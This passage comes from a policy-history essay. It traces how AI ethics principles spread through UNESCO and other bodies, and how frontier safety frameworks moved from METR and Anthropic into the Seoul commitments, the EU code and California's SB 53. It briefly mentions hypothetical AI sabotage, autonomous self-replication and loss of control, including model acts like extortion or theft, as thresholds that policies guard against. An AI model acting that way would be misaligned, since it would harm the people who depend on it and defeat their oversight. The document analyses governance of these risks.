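The Chinese authors did not need a foreign adviser to learn the common themes, because Zeng already knew the earlier texts well. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which Zeng and two colleagues had published in 2018, compared other people's lists. Corrêa and colleagues later drew documents from the collection that grew out of it. The Chinese and Western groups therefore did not arrive at similar lists independently.

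The Chinese government had its own reasons for wanting principles. It had called for an ethical framework in its 2017 AI plan, and Zhu writes that it wanted more "discourse power", meaning a greater say in how the world discusses and regulates AI. These reasons are a better explanation for China's principles than Zeng's or Xue's interests.

Zeng's influence shows in the *Beijing AI Principles*' least common idea, "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and AI. Zhu traces it to the Chinese philosophy of harmony. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centred principles somewhat short-sighted. Zeng argued that future systems might become conscious or moral agents, and that humans would then have to change as well. Zeng did not get this idea from the British group, which had insisted that robots are simply products, or from the OECD, which had put "human-centred values" in a heading.

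Zhu also suggests that the concerns of prominent scholars developed into the official guidelines, but the evidence for this is weaker. Zhu found 328 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics, of which 289 dated from 2020, after the guidelines. In the 262 articles Zhu analysed, privacy was the most common concern (99 articles) and transparency the least common of the ten Zhu names (37). Journal articles and guidelines are different kinds of writing, but if Chinese drafters had started from their colleagues' concerns, transparency would not have been an obvious principle to choose.

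### How UNESCO's experts started

UNESCO's Recommendation is easier to trace because drafts survive from several stages. In April 2020 the secretariat gave the 24 experts who were to write the Recommendation its working paper, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which contained an outline, a 16-page table of possible principles and a list of sources. Japan paid for the paper. The quotation at the top is from John Havens, who ran IEEE's ethics initiative.

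The group had several links to earlier bodies. IAEA's short biography *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* shows that the group's chair, a South African philosopher, also belonged to UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, which had already drawn up AI principles from international conventions and academic literature. The group also included Zeng and, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*, an Indian diplomat who had led the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation. UNESCO had belonged to the OECD's expert group and observed the EU's, so its staff knew both texts regardless of who the 24 experts were.

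Gabriela Ramos, who ran the project at UNESCO from mid-2020, came from the OECD, where she had been chief of staff and G20 representative. She could plausibly have carried ideas from the OECD to UNESCO, but the experts had finished their first version before she arrived. Her department then helped shape the advice they received on it. UN CEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* describes a joint submission from UN agencies in July 2020. UNESCO led the drafting and Ramos moderated the meeting, so UNESCO's staff were in effect advising its own experts.

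The public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments, and the 24 experts finished revising their text by early September. They could not have read and weighed so many comments in a few weeks, so the staff must have done much of the sorting.

### A sentence from a survey

One passage in the experts' first version came from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who had been counting principles. They had warned that the dominance of richer countries "raises concerns about neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness". In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the experts wrote that poorer countries were underrepresented, "which raises concerns about neglecting local knowledge, cultural and ethical pluralism". They also ended the sentence with "global fairness" and named nearly the same regions.

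A match this long almost certainly means the text was borrowed. None of the three researchers had to be in the group, because any of its staff or experts could have been working from the article. Surveys of principles also contributed to the convergence they recorded, by giving later drafters a ready-made account of what others had said and left out.

### Harmony and Ubuntu

Zeng did have a seat. According to Zhu, who relies on a Chinese article, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value, and several Asian and African experts and officials supported the proposal. Other representatives rejected the word "harmony" and the Chinese government's phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind". The value became "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

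The drafts support part of this account. The first version has a value called "Living in harmony". By September, in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it had become "Living in harmony and peace". Both drafts also list the little-known Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles among earlier initiatives. By June 2021 these principles had been removed from the list, but the other six initiatives from September remained.

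But the UNESCO rapporteur gives the value a different origin. When the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph on human interconnection came from, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The wording of the first version fits this origin. It describes each person as part of something larger that is "diminished when others are diminished", which is very close to Desmond Tutu's well-known description of Ubuntu.

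Most likely, the value had more than one source, and the experts who wanted Chinese harmony and those who wanted Ubuntu found that one paragraph could include both. Zeng's own idea of symbiosis with AI, which made the Beijing principle unusual, is missing from the adopted text. The September draft referred to "harmonious coexistence between humans, non-humans, and the natural environment", and "non-humans" could have included machines. The adopted text refers to humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

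### What governments changed

Governments kept the experts' framework of four values and ten principles during the negotiation. The ten principles include all five common themes, along with sustainability, human oversight, public literacy and a few others. Most of the changes were to individual phrases, and several of them reduced what governments were expected to do.

| Experts' draft, September 2020 | Text after negotiation, June 2021 |
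|---|---|
| Ethical standards can help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | They can help in "developing AI-related norms" |
| The grounds of discrimination include sexual orientation and gender identity | The agreed list names neither, but ends with "any other grounds" |
| People have a "right to be aware" that an algorithm is making a decision | People should know, but the word "right" has gone |
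| States should apply the Recommendation | States should apply it "on a voluntary basis" |
| The preamble names the OECD, EU, IEEE, UNI and other earlier work | An annex to the rapporteur's report names it |

The first change matters most for convergence. Some governments objected that nobody had a mandate to harmonise the world's AI laws, and that a variety of laws might be better because it left room for improvement. They were willing to share principles but not to commit to similar laws.

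Moving the list of earlier work to an annex also meant that anyone reading only the Recommendation cannot see that the drafters had the OECD, EU, IEEE and UNI documents in front of them. Governments said they wanted to avoid long lists that would go out of date. Iran wanted the list deleted altogether, because there was no consensus on what the documents contained.

Elsewhere in the text, a majority kept the experts' wording. They kept protection for whistle-blowers despite the concerns of Russia and Iran, and the rule that AI systems should not have legal personality, although Japan thought it too early to close that discussion. They also kept a sentence on disclosing code and data, which Singapore worried might threaten privacy and trade secrets.

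Poorer countries had more say at UNESCO than in any earlier forum. The rapporteur was Namibian, Bangladesh and Mexico each supplied a vice-chair, and UNESCO had held consultations in every region. Iran and others won references to development. But only about a quarter of the member states sent written comments on the draft, and nearly all the non-governmental texts on the experts' list came from organisations in Europe or North America. UNESCO let more people amend the common list of principles, most of which already existed.

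### Testing the rival explanations

Common roots in older fields explain some of these findings better than any adviser's influence does. Privacy and non-discrimination were already law in many countries, so a company and a trade union could both include them without reading each other's work. There is direct evidence of these roots at UNESCO. The staff who supported the experts came from its bioethics section, and the September draft cites UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and many human-rights treaties.

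Bioethics accounts for less of the agreement among AI principles than it seems to. If drafters had taken their lists from its four usual principles, all four should be common, but only 41 of the 84 documents mention doing good and 34 mention freedom or autonomy. Transparency, the most common principle, is not one of the four. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also named their categories using the ethics literature, and counted "safety" and "security" as non-maleficence. An engineer might have sorted the same passages into engineering principles.

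Old roots also cannot explain why transparency rose so suddenly. In the sample that Corrêa and colleagues collected, it was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014, but it led the list in 2018, when 61 of the 200 documents appeared. They suggest that public scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data and the first death caused by a self-driving Uber drew attention to AI ethics. The EU's data-protection regulation also took effect in 2018. Advisers like Winfield had been asking for transparency since 2010, and demand for it spread when events made it urgent.

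State interests best explain why the texts are so weak. About 98% of the 200 documents offer guidance without legal force, and fewer than a fifth of those from governments propose anything binding. The same interests account for most of the changes in the table above. But governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote only 26 of the 84 documents in the first survey, so their interests cannot explain why companies and charities chose the same themes. State interests also do not explain why UNESCO's members, who disagreed about so much, kept the experts' ten principles.

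The secretariat's work explains the structure of UNESCO's text better than the membership of the expert group does. Secretariat staff supplied the outline, the candidate principles and the sources, and later merged the comments. A different 24 experts given the same papers would probably have produced a similar list. This explanation applies only where there was a secretariat, so it doesn't account for the corporate lists or the *Beijing AI Principles*. It also leaves open how much individuals within the secretariat, such as Ramos, influenced the text.

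Vague wording helps to explain why 193 states could adopt one text once somebody had chosen its themes, but not why they agreed on those themes in particular. "Dignity" and "solidarity" are at least as vague as "fairness", and anyone could have endorsed them without giving anything up, yet few of the 84 documents mention either.

The influence of individual experts best explains the unusual ideas: "explicability" in the EU guidelines, symbiosis in the Beijing principles, and perhaps Ubuntu at UNESCO. Other bodies were also most likely to drop these ideas. When few people hold an idea, it is easy to trace to the person who brought it to a negotiation, but it also has few defenders if a government objects. The themes that spread furthest had so many supporters that they didn't depend on any one person.

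### Same words, different meanings

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena themselves raise a more serious objection, that there was little convergence at all. They found that documents with the same principles differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. For transparency, some documents recommend that companies publish source code, while others recommend that they disclose how they use data or who is responsible. Data-protection offices and non-profit groups tend to call for audits, while companies tend to call for technical solutions. The documents also differ on whether only humans can be accountable.

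Some of the principles also conflict in practice. A developer may need more data about minorities to make a system fairer, even though protecting privacy requires collecting less. Developers cannot resolve this conflict by consulting a list that includes both principles without ranking them.

Two documents can use the word "privacy" and mean very different things by it, but a survey that counts the word scores them as agreeing. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from Fjeld's survey. A Chinese white paper of 2018 accepted that AI might gather more information about people than they had consented to share, and did not treat this as a breach of privacy. An Indian strategy paper of the same period argued that the public must become much better informed so that people could give real consent.

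Shared wording still shaped later law. Legislators in Brussels and Strasbourg adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, and the EU's seven ethical requirements supplied most of the subjects that its AI Act regulates. Governments seem to have expected the words to matter. Between UNESCO's two formal sessions, officials spent more than 40 hours arguing over phrases in a non-binding text, and they took particular care to remove the word "right".

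Both sides have a point, because the shared lists settled which subjects an AI law would be expected to cover but not what it would require. When the EU had to decide what "transparency" meant for a company selling a recruitment system, it turned to product-safety law. A country with other traditions could use the same word for a quite different duty.

### Did adherence change national policy?

It is hard to measure whether signing these texts changed what governments did. A fair test would compare countries that adhered with similar ones that did not, before and after the adherents joined. But most adherents to the OECD Recommendation are rich countries that would probably have written AI policies anyway. The effect of UNESCO's Recommendation is even harder to measure because every member state adopted it, which leaves almost no countries for comparison.

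UNESCO has at least tried to make its text useful. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) describes a network of experts who advise governments on request, using one method to assess a country's readiness and another to assess a system's ethical impact. During the negotiation, Russia had objected to the emphasis on evaluation, and the members agreed that UNESCO would work only with "interested" states. Any comparison between countries that used these tools and countries that did not would therefore have to account for the fact that the first group volunteered.

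Supporters can point to Chile, where UNESCO may have helped to revise an existing AI policy. IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils, reported in a headline that the country had launched a national AI policy and introduced a bill "following UNESCO's recommendations". Chile had published its first AI policy in October 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so UNESCO did not inspire the original policy.

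China has regulated AI without adhering to the OECD's text. It introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, before the EU passed its AI Act. Its government had endorsed the same five principles through the G20, but that endorsement does little to explain rules that also require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

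## From 2023: Company safety frameworks become commitments and law

In September 2023, companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, began publishing frontier safety frameworks, in which each developer sets rules tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The frameworks address questions that principles like accountability leave open, such as what a developer should do if its new model can help somebody make a biological weapon. By January 2026, California law required large developers to have one.

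### What a framework contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework and has since revised it eight times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds. It took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* in mid-November.

| Threshold | When a model crosses it | What Anthropic plans to do |
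|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Screen requests with classifiers, vet users who need exemptions, test for ways around the filters, protect the model from theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need | Apply the same protections to more kinds of request and advise governments on early detection |
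| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily, and it has so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Monitor the model and publish an assessment of its abilities and behaviour |
| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, test the model's alignment, research stronger security, get an outside review |

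The last threshold has been the hardest to define. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the gain would have to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely makes up for a slowdown with other causes, so progress could come to depend heavily on AI without crossing it.

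Anthropic tests what its models can do and how they behave, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with the results and its estimate of the remaining risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also ask for one.

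Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. A company would be most tempted to cut corners when a careless rival is close behind, but in that case Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing and does not promise to.

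Other developers make different promises. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse before Google releases a dangerous model. Google may still use the model internally or develop it further without those safeguards if it judges the model's security adequate. It may also accept more risk if rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, rules out deploying a model if OpenAI judges the risk remaining after safeguards to be unacceptable.

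### METR and Anthropic, September 2023

The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a small team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent non-profit METR. It belonged to the Alignment Research Center, which the researcher Paul Christiano had co-founded. On 26 September 2023 the team described what it called a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components:

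- limits, the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections against those dangers
- evaluations that catch early warning signs
- a response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping its word

In METR's example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that no attacker could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that could not keep users from getting this help would have to keep the model out of use, even internally, and one that could not prevent theft would have to stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

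There is good evidence that the idea went from METR to Anthropic, although Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with framing and language, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it. Anthropic's first policy also had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. And OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic's, credits METR with introducing the proposal.

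METR also left an unusually clear record of whom it had consulted. It wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and in a footnote cited statements by a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic. The senator was almost certainly Scott Wiener, who had outlined an AI safety bill that month. The idea later appeared in a California statute and a British government paper, so the footnote is dated evidence of a kind mostly missing from the history of the earlier principles.

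METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough. In October 2023 it edited its post because readers feared it was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation. It also suggested an escape clause for companies whose competitors were rushing ahead. A company that had exhausted its other options, including lobbying for regulation, might continue, provided it openly told its staff, board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

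### From British guidance to the Seoul commitments

Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government sought safety policies from the leading AI companies. Donelan asked for them in September, and on 27 October, less than six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, the government issued guidance for the companies. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* covers nine practices, starting with "responsible capability scaling". In the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, officials called responsible capability scaling a new framework that several companies were already putting into action.

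The people behind the idea had good access to the UK government. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government unit for studying such models, had put Christiano on its advisory board along with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals among the Taskforce's first partners. The Taskforce then hired Jade Leung, a specialist in safety protocols who had worked at OpenAI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Christiano and Bengio also reviewed the UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the summit, but only as commentators.

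Companies also helped to shape the guidance. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* answers under nine headings the government supplied and is dated 5 October, three weeks before the guidance came out. Officials could therefore see what companies were willing to do before finalising their recommendations. Officials kept the link between capabilities and safeguards, but presented it as a promising idea that no company had to adopt.

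The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a firmer commitment. Sixteen companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them and publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea, the Gulf and China had therefore accepted METR's pause in an international text. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for missing the deadline.

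The British and South Korean governments issued the text without naming its authors, so it is hard to trace any one person's influence on it. By then Leung was chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of the Taskforce, and Christiano was head of AI safety at its American counterpart.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul commitments and its second version six days before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined the commitments later and twelve that have published a policy. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the 20 signatories had published nothing by late 2025, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered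 on-device AI.

### The EU code and its chairs

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly a thousand people and organisations joined. According to the Commission, they split into four working groups, and the office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs.

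These chairs had more control over the wording than the OECD's experts had in 2019, because they wrote the drafts and no committee of delegates rewrote them. The Commission and the member states decided only at the end whether the code was adequate. Several of the chairs had worked on the same ideas elsewhere. Bengio, who was also leading the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on reducing risks. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former adviser to Donelan. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, came from GovAI, a research institute that studies frontier AI policy.

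The timetable was tight. Participants had two weeks to comment on the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which they received in mid-November 2024. In the *Second Draft*, published that December, the chairs acknowledged that the short interval had mostly limited them to clarifying the text and adding essential details. Comments on the *Third Draft* (2025) closed on 30 March. The final version was due in early May but did not appear until 10 July.

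The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every provider of such a model must assess to those that providers should merely consider. Civil-society groups objected, but the final code requires providers to assess only four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The chairs also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to ten.

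Critics blamed industry. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less opportunity to speak. The American government also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission that month. The letter came too late to explain the change on discrimination, but it may have influenced the final text. Companies had the access and motive to obtain both changes, but the chairs may simply have thought a shorter code about extreme risks was more workable.

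The safety chapter keeps the structure of a company framework and makes it stricter. A developer divides each risk it is required to assess into levels, decides in advance which levels are acceptable, and may continue with a model only if its risks fall within them. It must give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. It must also generally use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. In their introduction to the chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must meet the Act's requirements another way.

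The European Commission expects the safety chapter to matter only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might still indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which has the same four categories of risk, is some evidence for this. OpenAI probably added the manipulation category because the code required it, since the company admits that it is still at an early stage in assessing manipulation and doubts that tests before release are the best way to deal with it.

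### California

Wiener first tried to put such rules into law with SB 1047, which passed the California legislature in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency. One of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, had also helped to write the EU code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names him as vice-chair of the working group on transparency.

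Wiener then added the framework rules to SB 53, which he had introduced in January 2025 mainly to protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law reflects the work of the governor's group and omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits that earlier proposals included. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill.

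SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. This threshold is easy to check, but a developer that learns to build a dangerous model with less computing power could stay below it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also keep it current, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

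The law lets a company decide where to set its thresholds and when to stop, but it makes the company's own promises enforceable. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's framework.

The table shows what became of METR's five components.

| Component | METR, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, in force 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
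| Limits | The company names the capabilities it could not handle safely | The company defines intolerable risk | The company sets levels for four required risks | The company describes its thresholds |
| Protections | Matched to each danger | Enough to stay below the thresholds | Enough to make the risk acceptable | The company describes its safeguards |
| Evaluations | Regular tests for early warnings | Tests throughout a model's life | Compulsory, often with outside evaluators | The company describes its tests |
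| Pause | Until protections catch up | If the company cannot keep the risk below the thresholds | Until the risk is acceptable | None |
| Accountability | Outside critique and careful revision | Publication | Reports to a regulator, with fines under the AI Act | Publication, incident reports and financial penalties |

OpenAI's 2026 framework also uses language from California's statute. It treats a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as the statute. Its definition of loss of control includes acts by a model that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had committed them, and the statute lists the same crimes in the same order. Ideas that started in company policies have thus become legal definitions that companies now use.

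Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's.

### What became of the pause

While these governments were adopting the frameworks, Anthropic was loosening its own. In October 2024 it reduced METR's threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 of its framework, announced in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026), dropped the general commitment to hold back a model, regardless of what competitors did, until it had adequate safeguards.

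Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He argues that a pause by one company would do little good, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a costly pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

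Karnofsky also argues that a company could spend years without good evidence that a risk is either low or high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of a model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if a company stopped work and called for regulation without being able to show a clear danger, governments would think it was raising a false alarm.

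A critic could reply that pressure to fudge an assessment is a reason to let outsiders decide, not to remove the consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about a company's limits over commitments that nobody will keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic now says that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

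Karnofsky thinks regulators now require companies to have a safety policy but have not come close to requiring pauses or ambitious safeguards. That is right about California but slightly understates what the EU code requires, since it forbids companies that sign it from proceeding when a risk is unacceptable. Each company still writes its own definition of "acceptable", though a regulator can now challenge it.

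### The Hiroshima process

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders started a process to agree on rules for generative AI. Japan's communications ministry, MIC, ran the negotiations, as it had in 2016. Yoichi Iida, the MIC official who had moderated the OECD's 2019 session on where its principles came from, chaired the group of officials. The OECD's staff surveyed the G7 governments about risks and priorities and published the results in September.

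On 30 October, three days after the British guidance, the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct with eleven matching actions. The work had taken five months, whereas the OECD Recommendation had come three years after MIC's original proposal. MIC and the OECD now had a working relationship and agreed principles to build on, and ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for governments.

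Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, report on their capabilities and limits, protect them from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and adopt a risk-management policy. The code has no capability thresholds or conditions for pausing. Much of it resembles promises that seven American companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Most of the nine British headings do too, so this common source explains the overlap between the G7 and British texts better than MIC or METR does.

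Unlike the G20 in 2019, the G7 added a way to check on progress. The OECD designed a questionnaire based on the code, tested it with companies in 2024 and opened it in February 2025. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers but does not audit them. Twenty had reported by September 2025, when the OECD released its first analysis. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies, which suggests that MIC's encouragement had some effect.

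MIC and the OECD's staff were clearly important, but again more to the procedure than to the wording. Their questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the rules that companies can be fined for breaking came through London, Brussels and Sacramento.

### Compared with the early principles

METR's influence does better on the five checks than Winfield's, Bryson's or Hirano's. Its staff and collaborators had access to Anthropic, to the British government and, judging by METR's footnote, to Wiener. The timing fits. The textual traces include an unusual term in Anthropic's first policy and a recognisable phrase in the British guidance. Google lists METR, Anthropic and the British guidance among its framework's sources. OpenAI had little to gain from crediting METR.

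In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors had already proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to train or deploy them. Even without METR, someone would probably have turned this proposal into a company policy within a year or so. METR's main contributions were the format and the early date, which gave governments a working example just as they were looking for one.

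Shevlane's co-authors included Christiano, Bengio, Leung and Anderljung, who went on to advise or work for the British government, write the EU code or both. They came closer to Haas's definition of an epistemic community than the AI ethics advisers did, because they shared a belief about what causes the danger, a test (evaluations) and a policy to promote. But evaluations are much less settled than measurements of ozone, as Anthropic's nine months of inconclusive research showed.

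| | Early principles | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly nine years from the British workshop to the OECD text; three from MIC's proposal | Eight months from the first policy to Seoul; under two years to the EU code; two years to SB 53 |
| Origin | Academics, ministries and professional bodies | A non-profit evaluation group and a developer |
| Technical detail | Usually a paragraph or two for each principle | Thresholds, tests, security measures and reporting dates |
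| Legal force | None until parts of the AI Act, whose high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Binding in California since January 2026; in the EU, enforcement of the underlying law began in August 2026 |

The frameworks spread faster than the early principles, partly because they apply to so few companies and partly because those companies were already using them. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. The early principles lacked this advantage because in 2010 hardly any company had a practice that a government could copy. The drawback is that what companies are willing to do limits what the law requires. California required developers to have a framework, which was a small burden, but did not require the pause.

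Companies can also rewrite a framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its main framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, a stricter requirement than any in SB 53. Because California enforces whatever framework a company has published, such revisions can raise or lower the company's legal duties without a vote in the state legislature.

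## 2024 to 2026: Expert panels and the attempt to steer frontier AI norms

METR spread its idea in 2023 without a seat in any international body. Since then, governments have set up two formal expert panels on AI. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed an agreed limit on how capable AI models may become, a norm that goes much further than the safety frameworks.

### Two panels

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the first of these bodies, which produces the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can make it safer. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD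 and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel, but the writers, led by the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. Nominees could therefore criticise a passage but, unlike OECD delegates, could not block it.

Bengio says that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the report endorses no particular policy. But the report's evidence is hard to separate from advice. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, notes that the report recommends combining several risk management methods and highlights dangerous capability tests and incident reporting. Companies and regulators were already adopting both. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, provides the secretariat.

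The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve for three years, until February 2029, and must publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

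The UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates. António Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then proposed a list, which the General Assembly approved. IISD reports that the list included people from Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and two each from Germany and the United States.

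Some of the people involved had also worked on earlier AI principles. The International AI Safety Report lists 92 authors, including Yi Zeng, who wrote the *Beijing AI Principles* and helped to draft UNESCO's text. Amandeep Singh Gill, another of UNESCO's 24 experts, now heads the UN's digital technologies office.

The United States voted against the UN panel even though two of its members were American. Desmarais (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States, while China, Russia and European governments voted in favour. Gill responds to doubts that such a divided membership can agree by pointing out that scientists from rival countries worked together during the Cold War (Global Issues, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, 2026).

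There is little evidence so far that either panel has changed a government's decision. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) described only a plan for the findings to inform India's AI summit that month. The academics who advised California's governor cited the report's first edition in 2025, but among many other works. Bengio probably had more influence on policy as a chair of the EU's code of practice, where he could write the text himself. The UN panel's first report was not due until July 2026, so it has had little time to have an effect.

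### A limit on prediction

The proposal for a limit began with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November. He wanted developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people could better understand and monitor what AI systems do.

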